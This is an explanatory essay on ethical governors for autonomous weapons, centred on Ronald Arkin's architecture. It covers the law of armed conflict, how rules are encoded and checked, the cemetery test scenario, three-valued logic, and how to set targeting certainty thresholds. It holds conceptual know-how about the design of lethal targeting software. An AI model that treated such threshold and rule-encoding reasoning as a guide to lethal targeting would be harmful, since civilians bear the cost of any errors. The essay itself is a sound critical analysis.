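# Ethical governors for autonomous weapons and how they represent the battlefield

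## What an ethical governor is and what the law asks of it

An ethical governor is a software component that sits between an autonomous weapon's controller and its actuators, the parts that aim and release munitions. It blocks or changes any lethal action that would break a set of encoded rules. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the idea with students and colleagues between 2006 and 2009, with funding from the US Army Research Office. The rules come from the laws of war and the orders a force issues for a given operation. The governor applies them to a description of the scene supplied by sensors and databases, so a false description can lead to an unlawful attack even when every rule is correct.

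The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The directive classifies weapons by the operator's part in selecting and engaging targets, not by how advanced the technology is (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN arms treaty. Its December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator has set the parameters of the target. A drone sent to destroy any tank it finds in a valley therefore qualifies, because its software picks the tank. The United Nations transcript of the group's 2026 session distinguishes this from a case in which the attacking personnel have themselves identified a particular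 formation. The definition has some practical importance because states agreed in November 2026 to draw up an instrument within two years, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported.

Some weapons have had such functions for decades. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx gun that defends ships, the Navy's Aegis system, the Patriot air defence system and Harpy-class loitering munitions, all of which can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a human firing each shot. They mostly engage missiles, aircraft and radars. Arkin's project concerned robots that would also fire on people, for which the law requires much more than recognising a shape.

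### The legal tests

The law of armed conflict binds the people who plan, order or carry out an attack, whatever weapon they use. Many of its targeting rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives, so a pilot may bomb an ammunition depot but not the bakery across the street. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage, so a commander may not level an occupied apartment block to kill one sentry. The duty to take precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm. For example, a drone crew about to strike a bridge waits until a bus has crossed it. Verification is the precaution most directly at issue when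 software chooses the target. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, asks what verification requires in that case.

Rules of engagement are a force's own orders on when, where and against whom it may use force in a given operation. They may be stricter than the law but cannot permit what the law forbids. For instance, the law might allow an attack on an enemy convoy anywhere along a road, while the rules of engagement allow it only inside a marked zone.

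Little of this can be determined from how a person or thing looks. An enemy soldier is a lawful target whether he is fighting or asleep in his barracks, but not once he has surrendered or wounds have put him out of action. A farmer is protected, but he loses that protection while he buries a bomb in a supply road and regains it when he is no longer taking part in hostilities (lawyers disagree about exactly when that is). A machine gun on the roof can turn a school into a military objective, and the school can become a civilian building again after the gunners leave. A pickup truck is a target while it is full of mortar rounds, but not when it carries a family later that day. Hospitals have stronger protection, which they lose only if someone uses them for acts harmful to the enemy and, as a rule, only after a warning has been ignored.

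An attack on a lawful target may still be unlawful under the rule of proportionality because of the harm it would do to civilians nearby at the time. The military advantage weighed against that harm also changes. Destroying a bridge, for example, brings a larger advantage just before an enemy advance than a week after it. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the Protocol requires attackers to treat that person as one.

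A camera can detect a rifle, but telling whether the person holding it is a soldier, a shepherd guarding his flock or a man about to lay it down requires knowing what happened before, what is going on around him and sometimes the local customs. An encoded version of the law needs these facts as inputs.

### Arkin's project and its hypothesis

Arkin proposed the work in 2006 and received a three-year grant of $300,000, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. The grant funded a survey of opinion in the first year, the design of the system in the second and a prototype in the third. Arkin told the magazine that the subject had been "a hard sell", and it was unclear at the time when the Pentagon would use the result, if ever. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), the final report to the Army, describes the technical aim as an artificial "conscience".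 The design is more limited than that term suggests. It consists of constraints, drawn mainly from the laws of war and rules of engagement, and procedures for applying them.

The project was based on the hypothesis that robots could come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* gives six reasons. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when identification is uncertain, even if it is destroyed as a result. It may carry sensors that soldiers lack, such as radar that penetrates walls. Its designers can leave out fear and anger. It need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin considers this one of the likely reasons the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot could also combine more information, from more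 sources, faster than a person can. Finally, in a mixed team, it could monitor everyone's conduct and report violations, which might deter some of them.

For the human side of the comparison, Arkin uses a 2006 report from the US Surgeon General's Office on soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. High levels of anger roughly doubled the likelihood of mistreatment.

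These figures are fair evidence that troops fall short and that emotion has something to do with it, but they are weaker support for the hypothesis as a whole. "Mistreatment" in the 10% figure meant needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone, which a check on weapon release isn't meant to stop. Surveys of soldiers also can't show whether a robot could tell a fighter from a civilian. Arkin does not claim that robots could do this yet. He expects them to be imperfect but better than people, and he lists discriminating combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remain. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, explicitly assumes that accurate discrimination, with a measure of its uncertainty, is achievable, and acknowledges that it was beyond the state of the art in most situations when the paper was written.

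The name "governor" comes from the device James Watt used on the steam engine. Two weighted arms turn with the engine's shaft. As the engine speeds up, they swing outward and, through a linkage, close the steam valve, which slows the engine. The ethical governor in Arkin's design similarly leaves the robot's behaviour alone until a proposed action falls outside set bounds. The analogy fits the device's position better than its input, because no sensor directly detects the lawfulness of an attack in the way that the weighted arms respond to the engine's speed.

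### What the survey found

The project's other task was to find out what people would accept. In *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, Moshkina and Arkin (2007) surveyed people online about a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control, and an autonomous robot that makes its own decisions about lethal force. Averaged over military roles such as sentry duty, reconnaissance and direct combat, 85% accepted the soldier, 73% the controlled robot and 51% the autonomous one. For situations that involve taking human life, acceptance fell to 68%, 56% and 33%. According to the final report, 56% rejected killing by an autonomous robot.

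Acceptance of autonomous robots depended on their role, with 85% of respondents accepting them for reconnaissance and 30% for crowd control. Moshkina and Arkin suggest that people object more where a robot might use force against noncombatants. Most respondents (66%) wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, 59% thought it acceptable for a robot to refuse an unethical order, and 69% expected robots to make wars easier to start.

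These percentages do not represent public opinion. The survey had 430 usable answers, 54% of them from people with experience in robotics research, and only 11% of participants were women. Respondents found the survey through robotics newsletters, newsgroups, talks and press articles, and Moshkina and Arkin say that the sample is self-selected and does not fully represent the population they wanted to study.

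The questions about roles and situations were based on the premise that the robots followed the same laws of war and code of conduct as soldiers, which matters more for the governor than the exact figures. Some respondents may not have believed this premise. But those who accepted it and still rejected killing by an autonomous robot were rejecting a law-abiding one, so a governor that worked perfectly would give them no reason to change their answer.

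### The four parts of the architecture

The governor is one of four parts of Arkin's architecture. Before a mission, the responsibility advisor shows the operator who will be responsible for deploying a machine that can kill. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) presents a prototype of this advisor. During the mission, ethical behavioral control constrains the behaviours inside the controller that generate the robot's actions, so that ideally the controller proposes only permitted ones. The ethical governor then checks each lethal action the controller proposes before the actuators carry it out. If something still goes wrong, the ethical adaptor uses a computational model of guilt to change the robot's later behaviour.

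The final report lists separate prototypes of the governor, the advisor and the guilt mechanism, all built in MissionLab, the laboratory's software for specifying and simulating robot missions. It presents ethical behavioral control as a design recommendation. The governor therefore has to do more to prevent unethical actions, since a controller without built-in constraints may propose anything.

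Arkin and colleagues describe the governor as largely a "bolt-on" component and define its task formally. Let ρ be the response that the controller proposes, P the set of all possible responses, and P_l-unethical the subset of lethal responses that are unethical. The governor must keep every response in P_l-unethical from reaching the actuators. If ρ is in this subset, the governor replaces it with the null response ø, so the weapon does not fire, or with an acceptable alternative. It also notifies the robot's mission-planning component so that planning can restart, and alerts the operator to the possible violation.

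The definition leaves open how to determine which responses belong to P_l-unethical. Whether a response belongs there also depends on the situation, so releasing the same missile at the same coordinates may be lawful at noon and a war crime ten minutes later.

### From sensors to a decision

The governor works from a situation model, which is everything the system holds as true or probable about the objects, people and places in the scene, including their status and relations. In the prototype, the governor receives sensor readings, data about the proposed target, the controller's proposed action, the geographical limits of the mission and any available outside intelligence. A module turns these inputs into assertions, which are statements that the rule checker treats as true, such as "target is within the kill zone" or "target is near a medical facility". The checker compares the assertions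 with prohibitions, which forbid an attack under stated conditions, and obligations, which require one. It lets the action go forward only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. Another component then estimates the harm to civilians and searches the available weapons, targeting patterns and release positions for a combination likely to destroy the target with as little of that harm as possible. The weapon may fire only if this search finds an acceptable combination. The system rebuilds the assertions each time the controller proposes an action, so the result can reflect changes in the scene that reach the sensors or databases.

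The understanding objection is that a governor assumes the hard part of lawful targeting, understanding the situation, has already been done. Critics argue that it is easy to apply a rule to the assertion "the target is a combatant", and that the design takes for granted the judgement needed to reach that assertion.

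## How the rules are stored and checked

A false or missing assertion can lead to an unlawful attack or merely prevent a lawful one, depending on how the rule that uses it is written. Arkin's 2009 prototype is simple enough to show this in detail. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) notes that researchers generally credit this prototype as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

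### What a constraint contains

The prototype stores each rule as a constraint, which is a small database record. This is the one that protects cultural property:

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition | Determines how the checker uses the rule |
| Origin | Laws of war | Information for people |
| Short description | Cultural proximity prohibition | Information for people |
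| Full description | A ban on attacking cultural property, such as buildings dedicated to religion, art or science | Information for people |
| Activity | Active | Switches the rule on or off for a mission |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark | The condition that the checker evaluates |

"Discriminated" means the system has identified the target as an enemy with enough certainty to act on it. The design also classifies each constraint, for example as military necessity or proportionality, but the classification only affects the order of processing.

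A lawyer reviewing this rule would probably read the full description, while the software evaluates only the logical form, and the two differ. The description forbids attacks on cultural property, but the logical form forbids attacks on any identified target near cultural property, so it would protect a tank parked beside a museum. The logical form also has no exception for a building the enemy is fighting from, and it doesn't define "near". The module that generates the assertions determines whether a target 200 metres away counts, so someone could read every rule in the system without learning how far the protection extends.

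Arkin and colleagues hold whoever writes the rules of engagement, and whoever translates them into a machine-readable format, responsible for differences of this kind. They point out that poorly worded or poorly conveyed rules have already contributed to violations of the laws of war and to unnecessary deaths of soldiers. They therefore want any plan to deploy such a system to include verifying and testing the encoded rules.

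The rules also cover only part of the law. In an interview with Weng, *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017), Arkin said that his group never tried to capture all the laws of war, which he considered impossible at that point. It encoded the ones relevant to narrow situations, such as clearing a building or countering a sniper.

Two databases, called long-term memory and short-term memory, hold the constraints. Long-term memory contains the laws of war and a force's standing rules, which stay the same from mission to mission. Changing them requires "two-key" permission. Short-term memory contains the rules of engagement for the current mission. In the design, long-term memory holds only prohibitions, so the authority to fire must come from short-term memory.

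Arkin and colleagues argue that an attack must be not only permissible but also required by the mission's rules. They think this makes it easier to assign responsibility, since the operator has to accept each obligation before the mission starts. However, "obligation" is too strong a word for what is in practice an express authorisation to attack a certain kind of target. Any applicable prohibition overrides an obligation, and an obligation never starts an attack, because the governor only checks attacks that the controller has already proposed.

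### From a proposed attack to a decision

When the controller proposes an attack, the evidence generator, which produces the assertions, posts them on the evidence blackboard, a store that the rest of the governor can read. The constraint marshaller fetches all active constraints from the two memories and passes them to the constraint interpreter, a logic program written in Lisp. The interpreter matches the assertions to the terms in each logical form and determines whether the whole expression is true or false. The controller's output reaches the actuators through the last component, the lethality permitter. If the interpreter sends the permitter a suppression message, the permitter changes that output to one without lethal force.

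The software has no list of the responses in P_l-unethical, the set that must not reach the actuators, so it uses the constraints as a substitute. Let C_forbidden be the active prohibitions and C_obligate the active obligations. An identified target passes the rule check only if:

- every c in C_forbidden is false, and
- at least one c in C_obligate is true.

The full procedure, in plain pseudocode, is:

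```
while lethal force is authorised, military necessity exists
      and someone has accepted responsibility:

    if the target is not sufficiently discriminated:
        do not fire

    else if any active prohibition is true:
        do not fire
        if the target has surrendered or is wounded:
            tell friendly forces to take a prisoner
        else:
            report the problem and replan

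    else if no active obligation is true:
        do not fire; continue the mission

    else:
        look for the weapon and release position
            that minimise harm to civilians
        if an acceptable combination exists:
            fire
        else:
            do not fire; continue the mission
```

Arkin and colleagues added the last "if" to the main algorithm in 2012 to handle a failure to select a weapon. In the 2009 listing, the search for a weapon led straight to the command to engage, although the separate procedure for choosing the weapon could return a failure. The 2012 version also added the option of substituting an acceptable alternative, whereas the 2009 definition had only the null response ø.

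The two conditions behave differently when a list is empty. If short-term memory contains no obligations, the second condition fails and the weapon can't fire. But if someone deletes or deactivates all the prohibitions, the first condition is automatically met, because no prohibition is left that could be true. The two-key rule for long-term memory is therefore an important safeguard.

The branch for surrendered and wounded enemies has a similar weakness. The software reaches it only after a prohibition has stopped the attack, so a prohibition must cover surrender and the evidence generator must have detected the surrender. If the sensors miss a soldier's raised hands, this branch does not protect him.

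### The cemetery scenario

Arkin's group tested the prototype in simulation. In one scenario, a fixed-wing drone flies a set route with orders to hunt groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones. In the first zone it finds a "muster" of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The researchers had set the controller to propose an attack on every enemy target it identified, so the governor was the only restraint.

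The evidence generator posts assertions that include:

- the target is within the kill zone
- the target is discriminated
- the target is near a cultural landmark
- the target is a muster.

The system counts the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so both parts of "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark" are true and the prohibition applies. The interpreter sends a suppression message, and the lethality permitter blocks the attack. The planning component receives the name of the prohibition so that it can inform the human commander. The check ends before the interpreter evaluates any obligation or estimates any harm.

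The funeral has no effect on the result. The rule would also protect soldiers setting up a mortar between the graves, and it would not protect a funeral in an open field.

Arkin and colleagues modelled the scenario loosely on an event in southern Afghanistan in July 2006. According to CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*, the US military considered bombing a group of more than 100 Taliban insurgents and decided against it. The military said in a statement that observers had watched the group "over a significant period of time" and determined that it was in a cemetery, probably holding a funeral for insurgents killed earlier that day. It gave no reason for not bombing the group. NBC News, which had published a photograph of the group, reported that officers wanted to fire missiles from a Predator drone but that the rules of engagement barred attacks on cemeteries.

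The prototype's rule differs from the restriction in this event in two ways. The encoded rule lists the laws of war as its origin, while NBC attributed the restriction to the rules of engagement, so the real restriction may have been a policy stricter than the law. An ordinary cemetery is a civilian object, but fighters don't gain legal protection by standing in one. Defense officials also told reporters that they couldn't promise to avoid religious and cultural sites in every case, because militants often take cover there, whereas the encoded rule allows no such exceptions.

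The other difference matters more for the understanding objection. In Afghanistan, people had to work out from a grainy image, over time, where the group was and what it was doing, whereas in the simulation the location was an input. Dennis and Fisher observe that the prototype's case studies supply the appropriate information up front. The scenario is good evidence that the interpreter applies its rules correctly, but it doesn't test whether a drone could recognize a cemetery.

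### When the cemetery is missing from the map

Suppose the scenario is the same, except that nobody has entered the cemetery in the database and the sensors don't recognise it. The evidence generator then has no landmark to measure a distance from. It might post nothing about landmarks, or post that the target isn't near one. Either way, the second half of the rule is false, so the prohibition is false.

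No other prohibition in the scenario applies, since the target is inside the kill zone and far from the hospital. The mission authorises attacks on musters, so an obligation to engage them is presumably true, like the prototype's rule that "Enemy convoys must be engaged". The search for an acceptable weapon uses the same picture of the scene, so it doesn't take the cemetery into account either. Unless that search finds some other expected harm, the drone fires, and omitting the cemetery has had the same effect as permitting the attack.

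Other gaps have the opposite effect:

| Missing assertion | Effect on the check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The target is near a cultural landmark | The prohibition is false | The attack may go ahead |
| The target is discriminated | The first test fails | The weapon does not fire |
| The target is a muster | The obligation to engage musters is false | The weapon does not fire, unless another obligation applies |

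Missing data about the enemy thus tends to make the governor withhold fire, while missing data about protected places tends to make it allow fire. One might want the reverse, since a cemetery is much easier to overlook than a hundred soldiers.

The wording of a rule can also change the result. An engineer could encode the scenario's prohibition on attacking enemy units outside the mission boundaries as either "NOT TargetWithinKillzone" or "TargetOutsideKillzone". These mean the same thing in English. But if the drone loses its position fix and the evidence generator can post neither assertion, the first version makes the prohibition true and blocks the attack, while the second makes it false and lets the attack through. In general, a missing fact makes a prohibition less likely to block an attack if the rule mentions the fact directly, and more likely if the rule mentions it after a NOT.

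In logic, the closed-world assumption is that anything not recorded in a database is false. (Arkin and colleagues use the same phrase for a different idea, that people can know and inspect all of a robot's beliefs.) Treating unlisted things as absent is reasonable for kill zones because commanders create them, so an area that isn't on the list is by definition not a kill zone. But cemeteries exist whether or not anyone has listed them, so not finding one in the database is much weaker evidence that none is there.

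### Adding "unknown" as a third value

One remedy is a logic with three values: true, false and unknown. In the logician Stephen Kleene's version, "A AND B" is false if either part is false, true if both are true, and unknown otherwise. If the target is discriminated but nobody has established whether a cultural landmark is nearby, the prohibition's value is unknown.

The governor's two conditions wouldn't need to change. The weapon can fire only if every prohibition is false and at least one obligation is true. An unknown prohibition would therefore prevent firing, and an unknown obligation would not count as true. The evidence generator would have to change so that it no longer reported "not near a landmark" just because it had found no landmark.

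Most of the work is in showing that the prohibition is false. This requires evidence that there is no cemetery, which a map that shows only known cemeteries can't provide. The database would also need to record which areas someone has surveyed, for what kinds of site and how recently. Without such records, almost everything would be unknown and the weapon would almost never fire.

Even good records might not be enough. As an invented example, suppose that clearing a target depends on 20 facts about protected people and places, and that the system can settle each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. It would settle all 20 only about 36% of the time (0.95^20), or about 82% of the time if it could settle each fact 99% of the time. Some of the attacks blocked by unsettled facts would be lawful, and some might be needed to protect soldiers under fire.

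Kleene's logic also discards some useful information. For instance, the sensors might establish that a vehicle is either a tank or an armoured troop carrier, but not which. If the mission authorises attacks on both, the authorisation applies either way. But "tank" and "troop carrier" are each unknown, so "tank OR troop carrier" is unknown too, and the governor blocks the attack.

A third value, "unknown", would let the system treat missing information differently from a violation. If a prohibition is true, the drone should leave the target alone. If it is unknown, the drone could take another look or ask the operator. Arkin and colleagues already propose something similar for identification, with the robot using tactics to raise its certainty about a target before engaging if that certainty is too low. The same could work for protected places, though a rural graveyard may look like a field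 from any angle.

A three-valued logic wouldn't help if the survey itself was wrong. Last month's records won't show graves dug last week, and the system would then treat "no cemetery" as an established fact. Operators would also have a reason to weaken the protection, because if a drone reported "unknown" at every second target, a commander might well tell the technicians to treat unknown as false, which would restore the original problem. It would probably work better to decide separately for each kind of fact whether it may default to false, allowing this for kill zones but not for hospitals or cemeteries. I think the added safety is worth the lost attacks for a weapon that fires on people, but the choice depends on how many missed targets a force is willing to accept.

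### What the choice of logic changes

The prototype uses propositional logic, which combines whole statements with AND, OR and NOT. "TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark" is one such statement, with no internal parts, so a rule that uses it can't refer to the particular landmark, its distance from the target or what people are doing there.

This becomes a problem once a rule has exceptions, such as the one for hospitals that the enemy misuses despite a warning. A propositional version of that rule might be:

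HospitalNearTarget AND NOT (HospitalMisused AND WarningIgnored)

Suppose two hospitals are near the target and the enemy is misusing only one of them. All three statements are true, so the prohibition is false, and the other hospital loses its protection too. An engineer could avoid this by writing a separate rule for each hospital, but only for hospitals already on the list.

First-order predicate logic can refer to individual things and their properties:

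∃x [Hospital(x) ∧ NearTarget(x) ∧ ¬(Misused(x) ∧ WarningIgnored(x))]

This means that some x is a hospital near the target and is not both misused and the subject of an ignored warning. The innocent hospital fits this description, so the prohibition is true and the governor blocks the attack. With a variable for time, a rule could also distinguish a school that has a machine gun on its roof now from one that had it yesterday.

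Arkin and colleagues wrote in 2012 that the governor requires only first-order predicate logic, and Arkin told Weng in an interview that much of the work was based on it. But the cultural-property rule they printed in 2012 is unchanged from 2009 and has no variables, so the cemetery scenario needs only propositional logic.

The design's diagram labels the rule-checking component "deontic logic", which is a logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. If O(a) means that action a is obligatory, then a is forbidden when O(¬a) holds, and in the standard version a is permitted whenever it isn't forbidden. The prototype also uses these ideas, but it doesn't express them in its formulas. Instead, the type field marks each rule as a prohibition or an obligation, and the algorithm applies the rule accordingly.

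A true deontic logic could express more about how duties relate to each other. For example, it could express that damaging a clinic is forbidden, but that anyone who does so must report it and call for medical help. The prototype's constraints can't express this because they only concern whether to fire. Arkin and colleagues consider deontic logic better suited to areas such as healthcare, which need deeper reasoning, and argue that the laws of war and rules of engagement state fairly clearly which actions they require or forbid. That description fits the ban on attacking hospitals, but it fits the ban on "excessive" civilian harm less well, and the prototype handles that ban with a numerical search.

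None of this would have protected the cemetery that was missing from the database. First-order logic can describe a landmark in detail only if the database contains it, and the standard deontic definition of permission again allows whatever isn't forbidden. Designers could instead limit the weapon to attacks that the software can prove permissible, so that a missing fact would leave the proof incomplete. But the proof would then need a premise stating that there is no cemetery nearby, which is the same problem as with the three-valued logic.

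Explicit rules have the advantage that people can check them afterwards. Arkin made this point to Weng, contrasting deontic logic with neural networks, whose results may be good but can't be explained. Dennis and Fisher also count the governor among the systems that can justify their decisions. After an attack on the unmapped cemetery, the governor's explanation would be that all prohibitions were false and an obligation was true. That would accurately describe the check, and investigators could see from the stored assertions that the landmark was missing. But the explanation wouldn't have warned the commander beforehand, because it would be the same for a lawful attack.

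## Turning uncertain evidence into yes-or-no facts

The rule checker needs each assertion to be true or false, but sensor data and intelligence are rarely that certain. At dusk, a camera might show a man carrying something long and thin, which could be a rifle or a hoe. Before the governor can apply any rule about him, some part of the system has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to call him a combatant.

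### The certainty value and the threshold

In Arkin's design, the robot's perception system describes each relevant thing it detects as a pair (p, λ). The perceptual class p is a category, such as combatant or noncombatant, and the certainty value λ is the system's confidence in that category. The system compares λ with a threshold τ. Each class has its own threshold, which someone sets for the particular mission before it starts. Briggs (2010), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a set of lecture slides on Arkin's work, gives the rule for a behaviour β, which is a function from what the robot detects to a response:

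- if λ < τ, β(p, λ) = ø, the null response
- otherwise, β(p, λ) is whatever response the behaviour computes.

If the system classifies the man at dusk as (combatant, 0.80) and τ is 0.95, the robot doesn't fire. It could try to raise its certainty, for instance by circling to see him from the other side. But that takes time, and the people the robot is supposed to protect may not be able to wait.

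The design doesn't specify how to calculate λ. Arkin's group planned to combine the robot's own perception with outside intelligence and expected the method to be probabilistic, but had not yet chosen one in 2009. The formal scheme also doesn't set a value for τ.

### What a threshold implies about costs

One way to choose τ is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that λ is the actual probability that the target is a combatant, and that the only options are to fire or to hold fire. Let C_wrong be the cost of killing a civilian and C_missed the cost of sparing a combatant. Then:

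- the expected cost of firing is (1 − λ) × C_wrong
- the expected cost of holding fire is λ × C_missed.

Firing has the lower expected cost when (1 − λ) × C_wrong < λ × C_missed, which rearranges to:

λ > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed)

If killing a civilian is 19 times as bad as sparing a combatant, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95.

| C_wrong : C_missed | Threshold τ | Civilians among 1,000 targets exactly at the threshold |
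|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 500 |
| 9 : 1 | 0.90 | 100 |
| 19 : 1 | 0.95 | 50 |
| 99 : 1 | 0.99 | 10 |
| 999 : 1 | 0.999 | 1 |

The formula also works backwards, so any value of τ implies how bad killing a civilian is relative to sparing a combatant. An engineer who picks 0.95 because it is familiar from statistics has decided, perhaps without noticing, that sparing 20 combatants is worse than killing one civilian.

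The threshold for firing rises if the robot can take another look. Suppose C_missed is 1, C_wrong is 19, and another look would settle the matter at a penalty of 0.1. Firing at once is then better only if its expected penalty, 19 × (1 − λ), is less than 0.1, so λ must exceed about 0.995. A threshold of 0.95 is too low in this case, because it would let the robot fire when another look would be better.

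The harm from missing a combatant also changes during a mission. If the man at dusk is about to fire on a patrol, C_missed might be ten times as high as it would be if he were walking home. With C_wrong still at 19, the threshold falls from 0.95 to about 0.66, and the formula would permit firing at someone who has about a one-in-three chance of being a civilian. A threshold fixed before the mission avoids this result because it doesn't account for the danger to the patrol.

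Who sets the ratio therefore matters a great deal. Arkin reports that, in the project's survey, the general public and roboticists were more in favour of higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, while more of the military respondents and policymakers favoured the same standards for both. The survey didn't cover thresholds, and its sample was self-selected. Still, it suggests that the people most likely to choose τ might set it lower than the public would.

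In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) look for a way to set comparable weights automatically when a commander simulates too many scenarios for a person to judge every ethical choice in them. Their methods weight force protection and proportionality according to how much the scores for each vary across simulated situations. They tried the methods on two made-up scenarios, using 1,200 samples drawn from a distribution instead of a real simulation. Two methods that used only these data gave force protection 54% and 50% of the weight, and both ranked higher the scenario in which force protection was more prominent. A third method, which also used an expert's estimates, gave proportionality 93% of the weight and reversed the ranking.

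This method gives an attribute more weight the further the expert's estimates are from the simulation's figures, so the 93% for proportionality reflects a larger difference between the two, not how important the expert considered it. Akay and colleagues also reason that casualties should count for less if they are high in every scenario, because they then do little to distinguish the options. That makes sense for ranking attacks, but a governor must also decide whether to attack at all, and high casualties under every option are a good reason not to. Akay and colleagues leave the final choice of a course of action to the commander, but they suggest that an autonomous system could also use the method to decide whether to fire.

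### The legal rule on doubt

The law has a rule for doubtful cases but sets no numerical threshold for doubt. The Case Matrix Network notes that the presumption that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian comes from Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I. Article 52(3) contains a similar rule for places. Dinstein explains that, in case of doubt, attackers should presume that a hospital or a church is in its normal use.

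The null response below τ works like these rules, because the robot holds fire unless the evidence is strong enough. The difficulty is deciding how much doubt should rule out an attack. If any doubt at all were enough, τ would have to be 1 and almost no attack would be lawful.

The US Department of Defense's 2015 law-of-war manual rejected the presumption, claiming that customary law contains no presumption of civilian status for persons or objects. The Intercept's *American drone assassinations may violate international law experts say* (2015) quotes the manual's reason, that a presumption might demand more certainty than "the realities of war" allow. An article in the *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series from West Point's Lieber Institute quotes the manual's claim. The article's author and two colleagues had argued in 2016 that the claim was clearly mistaken, though they acknowledged that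 it might be hard to say exactly how much doubt is too much.

The department adopted a presumption in 2023. According to another article in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series, the manual now bars an attack unless the available information, "evaluated in good faith", indicates that the person or object is a lawful target. The attacker must have an "honest and genuine belief" that it is, and what is reasonable depends on the circumstances. An engineer can't easily turn this into a value of τ, because good faith and honesty describe a person's state of mind. At most, a person can choose the software's value in good faith.

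Other commentators use degrees of certainty. Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* discusses a US policy that set a stricter standard for strikes away from active war zones. It argues that the law may require something close to that standard in the same situations, although many people assumed the policy was much stricter than the law. The choice of words could have large effects. If "reasonable certainty" meant 0.90 and "near certainty" meant 0.99, the first would treat a wrongful strike as 9 times as bad as wrongly holding fire, and the second as 99 times as bad. These numbers are only illustrative, as lawyers have not agreed on any.

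In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) reject the idea that the law sets a single threshold at which an attacker is "certain enough". They think such a threshold neither reflects how forces select targets nor gives proper effect to the balance the law is meant to strike. If they are right, even a well-chosen τ would be a simplification, and setting τ for each mission would only partly solve the problem, because circumstances differ between targets on the same mission. But letting the software adjust τ during a mission would give it the judgement that the fixed threshold was meant to replace. The more cautious option is to set a high minimum in advance and allow the software only to raise it.

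### Why a 95% accurate detector can usually be wrong

The cost formula assumes that λ is the probability that this target is a combatant. A detector's accuracy is a different quantity, and the two can differ greatly when combatants are rare.

Suppose a drone watches a town where 2% of the people are combatants, and its detector is right 95% of the time about both combatants and civilians. Out of 1,000 people, 20 are combatants and 980 are civilians. The detector flags 19 of the combatants, but it also flags 49 of the civilians, so only about 28% of the 68 people it flags are combatants. If the software sets λ to 0.95 because the detector is 95% accurate, everyone flagged will meet a threshold of 0.95, even though each of them is probably a civilian.

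Bayes' theorem gives the same result in a form that makes it easy to add evidence. It multiplies the odds before a reading by the likelihood ratio, which says how much more probable that reading is for a combatant than for a civilian:

odds after = odds before × (0.95 / 0.05) = (2 / 98) × 19 ≈ 0.39

Odds of 0.39 to 1 are a probability of about 28%. If the readings are independent given the person's true status, a second positive reading multiplies the odds by 19 again, which raises the probability to about 88%, and a third raises it to about 99%. The factor of 19 is unrelated to the cost ratio above.

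| Share of combatants | After one positive reading | After two independent ones | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.7% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 68% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 2% | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 27% | 87% |

The number of readings needed to reach 0.95 therefore depends on where the drone is, even with the same detector. In mass surveillance, combatants make up a far smaller share of the people observed than in most of this table.

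Independent readings are harder to get than the table suggests. A detector that mistakes a hoe for a rifle will probably do so again in a second frame from the same camera. If the two readings are fully correlated, the second adds no information and the probability stays at 28%. If the second has a 50% chance of repeating the first and is otherwise independent, the probability rises only to about 42%.

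This creates a problem for a robot that looks again when λ is too low. Software that treats three correlated frames as independent evidence will report 99% when the correct figure is 28%. Looking again helps if the new evidence is subject to different errors, as when a camera shows a rifle and a separate sensor detects a shot. Flying around the man may also help, but not if his clothes caused the detector's mistake.

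The base rate causes the opposite problem when combatants are common. If 97% of the people in an enemy camp are soldiers, everyone there, including the civilian cook, clears a threshold of 0.95 before the drone has examined anyone. Presence in the camp is evidence, but a presumption of civilian status seems to require some attention to the individual. A designer could require a minimum amount of evidence about the particular person as well as a high probability.

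### Representing ignorance separately from doubt

The 2% in the example needs a source, but if the drone arrives in an unfamiliar valley, nobody may know what share of the people there are combatants. A programmer might start from 50% because there are two possibilities, and a single positive reading would then raise the probability to 95%. That result would depend mostly on the programmer's made-up starting number.

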